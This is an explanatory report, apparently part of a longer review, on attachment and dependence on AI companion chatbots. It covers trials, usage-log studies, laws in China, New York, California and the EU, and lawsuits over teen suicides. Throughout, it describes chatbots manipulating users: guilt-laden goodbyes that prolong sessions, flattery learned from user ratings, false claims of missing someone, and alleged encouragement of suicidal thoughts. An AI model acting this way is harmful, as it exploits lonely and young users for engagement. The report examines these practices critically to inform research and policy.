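These results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. A warm chatbot can create more attachment than a cold one and still be easier to give up than Wordle. The choice of comparison can also make the same activity look risky in one trial and protective in another. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who discussed personal topics were less emotionally dependent than people who could discuss anything. In the British trial, people who discussed their emotions relied on the model more than people who argued about policy. The comparison groups may explain the difference, since people who can discuss anything can also bring up personal problems, which is much harder in a debate about policy.

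The trials also measured different outcomes. Sadness when a conversation ends can change within weeks, but a person's circle of friends probably changes more slowly. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent. Measuring only attachment would therefore have given a more worrying result than measuring only dependence.

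The Replika trial was also small. With fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, it would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so its lack of a clear result is compatible with a modest harm or a modest benefit. The British trial could detect much smaller differences, but only between kinds of AI.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5 per cent of participants had never used an AI companion, and those who had tended to finish the trial more dependent. People who seek out a companion may respond differently from people whom researchers pay to try one. In a three-week study that Guingrich and Graziano cite, 118 people were told to talk to an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and they liked it less as time went on. Another study followed 28 people who had recently started using Replika for 12 weeks, and their relationships with it gradually deepened. Better technology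 may explain part of this difference, but so may the fact that the Replika users had chosen their chatbot.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, then had 110 talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. If a few short chats are enough for that, much of the relationship must come from the user, and removing affectionate features from a product may affect established users less than new ones.

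*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users of companion chatbots, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Problematic use was highest in two groups that the researchers called "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". The second group suggests that users can be dependent without being lonely, so loneliness should not be used as a measure of dependence.

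A chatbot with memory also changes as it gathers information about its user. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that the chatbot in a user's 500th conversation is meaningfully different from the one in the tenth. Researchers therefore cannot safely extend a four-week trend to a year, particularly if the company updates the model in the meantime.

### Small shares of very large numbers

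Usage records cover the heavy users that trials mostly miss. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional signals, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They compared some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In the 4,076 survey responses the team received, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

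These usage records can also mislead about the effects of design. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional signals were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. The difference in ordinary use may arise because people who want an intimate conversation prefer to speak, not because voice makes conversations more emotional.

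OpenAI published an estimate of how many people are unusually attached to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at around that time, so

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

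The company warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures greatly. Suppose its software finds 80 per cent of the people who are attached but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. A measured share of 0.15 per cent would mean a true share of about 0.06 per cent, or 500,000 people. If the software flagged nobody wrongly but found only half of the real cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. These error rates are invented, but they show that the published figure could be too high or too low by a factor of about two without any large failure of the software.

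OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in these conversations by about 80 per cent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult examples found a 42 per cent reduction. Both figures measure the model's replies, not whether its users became less attached.

In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues rated attachment and dependency separately, each from none to severe. They counted attachment as severe if the user's identity had become bound up with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you", and dependency as severe if the user could not get through the day without the AI. According to The Decoder, about one conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment and one in 2,500 showed severe dependency.

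Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 83,000 with severe attachment and 40,000 with severe dependency. The number of people affected would be smaller, since one dependent user may have many conversations. These rates cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counts users over a week and sets a different threshold.

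A Claude model rated the conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human ones, so some cases it rated "severe" may have been moderate. But each rating covered a single conversation, so it could miss a habit spread over many.

The study found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since different people may have been giving feedback, or people may have started to trust AI with more personal matters. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential. Like the warm models' 11-point lead in their first session, this adds to the evidence from GPT-4o that immediate approval is a poor guide for training.

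### When a companion changes or closes

People's reactions to losing an AI companion are evidence of attachment that does not depend on a researcher's questions. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5. Both updates made users angry, but the Replika posts showed more sadness and more language associated with poor mental health. In both cases, users who had described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarizes similar evidence that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after such disruptions.

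People who post on a forum after an unwelcome update are not typical users, and their wording does not establish a diagnosis. An immediate increase in distressed posts also does not show how long the distress lasts. But an experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) supports the claim that the change itself causes grief. When an AI companion was made colder, users felt that it had lost its identity and mourned it. The option of restoring the original reduced the effect, but mourning was still more than twice as high as when nothing changed.

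Mourning does not prove that users are dependent, but it complicates the obvious remedy of making an overly affectionate chatbot colder. In the British trial, 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings. A company that abruptly removed a companion's warmth could hurt the users it was trying to protect, so it would do better to make the change gradually and warn them first.

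### How good is the evidence of benefit?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after every daily session with a chatbot. They were clearly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. De Freitas, who worked on the research, says that a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

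However, the benefit did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the control group, so the gradual decline probably came from taking part in the study. The analysis also left out anyone who missed a day, and people who got little from the chatbot may have been more likely to miss one. The study is still good evidence of short-term relief. Relief that wears off by the next day can be worth having, but it also gives people a reason to keep using the chatbot.

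De Freitas cites a later trial in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

In a six-week trial with students, researchers including De Freitas found that a wellness app with an AI companion reduced loneliness and improved well-being compared with no app. The result is encouraging because the trial had a group without AI and lasted longer than most. But that group received nothing in place of the app, so a daily exercise on paper might have helped as much. The companion was also designed for well-being, so its success is weak evidence that apps that sell romance or earn more from longer sessions would help too.

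The most serious claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey can't show what would have happened to them without Replika. Heavy users of ChatGPT might likewise have been lonely without it, so it would be inconsistent to accept one finding as proof and dismiss the other.

### Long use, minors and clinical harm

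None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, but some people have used the same AI companion for years. De Freitas mentions one study that followed people for 12 months, but it had no comparison group without AI. It is therefore unknown whether wanting keeps rising after the first month, levels off, or fades as the novelty wears off, and the British trial's results are compatible with all three possibilities.

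The main trials recruited adults, so they provide no direct evidence about children. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which De Freitas cites, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 13 per cent used one daily. A third had chosen one over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. Younger users might be more susceptible to dependence, because social sensitivity develops before impulse control, but no trial has tested this with relationship-seeking AI. Researchers would struggle to justify such a trial, because it would give children a chatbot designed to make them attached.

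No trial has shown that a chatbot causes a clinical disorder, but trials of this size could easily miss such an effect. They used short questionnaires about mood and loneliness, not diagnoses. In the four-week British trial, about 800 people talked to a warm model. If such a model seriously harmed one user in 1,000, the trial would be expected to include fewer than one case, and a single case could just as easily have had another cause. These results therefore neither refute nor support the claims of families who blame a chatbot for a death.

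Companies could produce better evidence than outside researchers can. When they introduce a warmer voice or a longer memory, they could delay it for some adult volunteers, chosen at random, and compare them with the other volunteers after a year. They would need to ask about sleep, friendships and failed attempts to stop, because their records cover only what happens inside the app.

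## How does the law treat systems that foster dependence?

Lawmakers have started to regulate companion systems without waiting for longer trials. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states that year. China has national rules in force, and the European Commission has proposed rules for the EU.

A law may apply to a company because of the type of product, a design feature such as simulated affection, the user's age, or a sign of harm such as talk of suicide. A law that covers only a narrow product category can miss many users, because most people who turn to AI for companionship use general-purpose chatbots. The law firm CMS describes a British plan to keep children away from chatbot features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Critics of rules aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots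 point out that general companion apps can also foster emotional dependency.

Most laws combine several triggers:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main triggers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | Product type, signs of distress or dependence | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Product type, signs of self-harm | State attorney general |
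| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | What the product can do, signs of self-harm, age for some duties | People injured by a violation, who can sue |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Age, design features | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | National authorities |
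| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Access by minors, design features | Nobody yet |

### Laws that start from the product

*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes China's rules for services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video. The rules don't cover customer service, work assistance, education or scientific research. Providers must label AI-generated content, remind users that they are talking to an AI, detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display an alert that the content comes from an AI. It must also send a reminder of the time after two hours of continuous use.

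The alerts may do little, since someone can know that a companion is software and still cancel plans with friends to talk to it. The rule on leaving is more useful. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop at once, and the provider may not try to prolong the conversation. That would presumably prohibit the "one more thing" hint from the experiment on goodbyes.

New York's law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The operator must tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. It must also have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000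 a day.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions (text reproduced in CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025). Eichen and Leong conclude in *Adam's Law* (2026) that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, whatever their makers intended. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice-controlled speakers.

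The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

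SB 243 does not limit AI systems' use of affection, flattery or memory. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps to prevent their systems from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed this requirement.

### Laws that start from age and design

California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes much further than SB 243 for users under 18. From July 2027, a company that lets them use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent it from doing several things that encourage attachment:

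- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- giving excessive praise
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going

The law also requires default settings that turn off push notifications and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over violations of most of the design duties, but emotional harm has to amount to serious emotional distress.

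Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California law would apparently not require the three-hourly break reminder, although the suicide protocol would still apply to users of all ages.

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act a week after California's governor signed Adam's Law. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use, according to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026). Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but small firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game could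 not activate a chatbot automatically for minors or display it prominently.

The proposal would generally ban children under 13 from holding accounts on certain social media and video platforms, but would let them use chatbots through parental controls. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions this difference, citing a June YouGov survey of French families. Forty per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26 per cent. Parents who do not know that their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to set limits on it. Only 32 per cent of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use.

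In November 2025, the European Parliament had called for a stricter rule, with a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and access from 13 with parental consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the KIDS Act before it becomes law, so the age rules may change.

### What EU law already prohibits

EU law has no framework specifically for AI companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may apply to them. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly because the app lacked adequate age checks.

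Article 5 of the AI Act bans two relevant practices. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

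These conditions fit dependence poorly. If flattery emerged from training on users' ratings, a regulator would struggle to show that it was purposeful. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require a purposeful technique, but the regulator would still need to link significant harm to a practice whose effects may build up over months. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that the Act does not match the timing, intentions and relationships involved in these harms. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC calls the Act's safeguards "feeble".

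### A lonely 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot on Monday about eating lunch alone. On Tuesday, the chatbot asks whether lunch went any better and says that it missed them. Which laws apply depends on where the teenager lives:

| Rule | Does it reach the chatbot? | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules | If the chatbot offers sustained emotional interaction | Reminders, an alert at signs of dependence, and an immediate exit on request |
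| New York's law | If its maker designed it to simulate a relationship | Reminders and a suicide protocol |
| SB 243 | Probably, because it remembers and can keep up a relationship | A suicide protocol, and break reminders if the company knows the user is a minor |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Probably, for the same reason | No memory unless a parent allows it, and reasonable measures against claims of emotion |
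| AI Act | Only if the conduct meets all the conditions of Article 5 | Probably nothing because of one remark |
| KIDS Act, if adopted as proposed | Yes, if it meets the definition of a general conversational chatbot | No memory of the lunch by default, and no simulated relationship likely to create dependency |

China's exclusions are hard to apply to this product because the same chatbot may both explain algebra, which looks like education, and offer comfort. Its maker could argue that the chatbot is excluded as an educational product. It could make a similar argument in New York, where the law exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for research or technical assistance.

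Only the two rules aimed at design deal directly with the remark "I missed you." It implies that the chatbot has feelings, so Adam's Law covers it even if the teenager never becomes dependent. Under the KIDS Act, someone would have to decide whether such remarks were likely to create dependency. Roeingh describes a similar companion and points out that none of its messages necessarily looks harmful on its own. A regulator would therefore need to see weeks of conversation, or test the chatbot over a simulated relationship of that length.

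California's law would probably allow the question about lunch if a parent turned memory on. The law does not list sympathy among the behaviors it prohibits, and asking about someone's day is not the same as claiming to have missed them.

### The memory problem

One reason to restrict memory is that it may deepen attachment, although Kirk and colleagues found little sign of this in adults over four weeks. The Commission also worries that memory lets companies accumulate sensitive information and reinforces harmful patterns in later conversations.

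Memory can also protect the user. If the 15-year-old mentioned suicide on Monday night and wrote on Tuesday that "today is the day", a chatbot with no memory might ask whether they had an exam, but one that remembered Monday's conversation could recognize an emergency.

The KIDS Act would therefore prohibit chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where this is necessary for safety. Adam's Law similarly excludes information needed to ensure the child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. If a company has warned a parent of a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, Adam's Law also requires it to preserve for at least three years the conversations that indicate the risk, so the company may still have conversations that its chatbot cannot use.

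One way to use the exception would be to keep a short safety note, separate from the rest of the conversation. It might record that the user mentioned suicide on Monday and received a crisis number. The chatbot could consult the note when deciding whether to offer help, but not when choosing a friendly greeting.

It is much less clear what else belongs in the note. A teenager who mentions eating lunch alone has usually just had a bad day, but the remark could be an early sign of a crisis. Storing every sad remark would rebuild the memory the rule was supposed to remove, while storing only explicit mentions of suicide would miss teenagers who never use the word. A company could test where to draw the line by giving clinicians the same simulated conversations with different amounts of history and checking which emergencies they miss.

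Memory may also weaken a chatbot's other safeguards by carrying an earlier harmful conversation into a new one. Adam's Law appears to let companies leave memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if they have effective protection against this weakening. Users of that age may also reopen an old conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

### What the lawsuits have and have not established

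In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the app's characters had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the app's design had made him dependent.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Telos' opinion piece *Protecting children’s minds* says that she "characterised their algorithmic outputs as a defective product". This overstates the ruling, because Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused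 the death. She was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so she assumed that the allegations were true and decided whether they would add up to a legal claim.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on who was right, so it is not evidence for either side's account.

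Politicians have nevertheless treated some of the allegations as fact. While promoting SB 243, Senator Padilla's office wrote that when Setzer told his chatbot companion he was struggling, it could not respond with empathy or direct him to help, a claim no jury ever tested.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had designed it to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Naming the law after him does not settle either party's claims.

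### Can addictive design be a product defect?

American law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. A product can have a defective design even if every copy works exactly as intended. In many states, courts compare the design with a reasonable alternative. In rough terms, a design is defective if

harm that the alternative would foreseeably prevent > cost of the alternative,

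where the cost includes any loss of usefulness. A kettle whose lid falls off when someone pours from it is defective if a cheap catch would hold the lid in place.

Under this theory, simulated distress, constant notifications or a lack of age checks in a companion app is like the missing catch. An obvious alternative to the manipulative goodbyes is to replace "You're leaving already?" with "Goodbye", which would cost the company almost nothing. Removing memory would be a harder case because users would lose something they value, and some could lose protection in a crisis.

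Plaintiffs focus on design partly because claims about a chatbot's words are harder to win. If a parent sues over a particular sentence, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects it. A complaint about missing age checks does not depend on what the chatbot said. The distinction is less clear for simulated affection, a design feature that consists entirely of what the chatbot says. Courts also have to decide whether software counts as a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods.

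The plaintiff must then prove that the defect caused the injury. The experiments on warmth and goodbyes could help show that a design increases attachment or makes users slower to leave, but they cannot show why a particular teenager died. Conversation logs and evidence about the rest of the teenager's life might help explain the death.

A successful lawsuit can compensate a family and show other companies what to avoid, but it comes after the harm. Lawsuits also work better for severe injuries than for common, mild ones. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may have lost a great deal but have no claim that a lawyer would take.

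### Objections and replies

The thresholds are vague. A provider has to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependency, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Article 14 also does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a model affectionate without anyone intending it.

The Commission's approach is to require providers to assess the risks before release, and to require most of them to keep monitoring afterwards. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the aim more simply as stopping chatbots from acting as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). Neither the approach nor her description defines how much attachment is too much. California's list is easier to follow because a tester can check whether a chatbot claims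 to have feelings. But a list can miss new tactics, and "excessive" praise is still a matter of judgment.

**Age checks threaten privacy** because a company that wants to identify 15-year-olds has to check adults too. Ambrose (2026) counts age verification among the ineffective measures that legislators have copied from social media laws, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of a civil liberties group to a federal bill that would impose the same approach on all parents (*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

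Senator Padilla's office replies that California's method protects privacy. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system collects their age and gives apps only an age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). This reveals less than a passport would, but a child using a parent's old tablet may be identified as an adult. The age range may also be unavailable when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser. In that case, Eichen and Leong expect companies to use methods such as facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age, under regulations that California has yet to finalize. A company can avoid age checks altogether by giving every user the protections meant for children, but adults would then face limits they may not want.

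**Isolated people could lose a source of comfort.** Yang describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-eastern China, who talks to a smart speaker every day. It never gets impatient when she repeats a question, and her children cannot always be with her.

Regulators mostly reply that they are restricting designs rather than companionship. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point when he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, he supported protecting children but not in a way that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". That is a good reason to regulate guilt appeals rather than ban companions, but it does not fully answer the objection, because some users may find a less affectionate chatbot less comforting.

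**Abrupt withdrawal can cause grief.** The Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended customized AI agents in response to the new rules, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of dead relatives. As Yang describes them, the rules call for reminders, crisis intervention and an easy exit, so the platforms may have removed more than they had to. A company facing a vague rule may find it safer to close a feature than to redesign it. Someone who had talked every day to a recreation of a dead parent could feel bereaved a second time.

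Regulators have said less about this objection than about the others. China's rules protect users who want to leave a companion, which is the opposite problem from having one disappear. Adam's Law does not require companies to give notice before withdrawing a companion. Lawmakers could require companies to warn users in advance and let them save their conversations, with an exception for features that put users in immediate danger.

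**Different state laws may conflict.** Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. A national law could help, but Congress is divided. In August 2026, a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals that clashed with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless".

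*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would be especially damaging because it would leave out users like the lonely 15-year-old in the example, who never opened a companion app.
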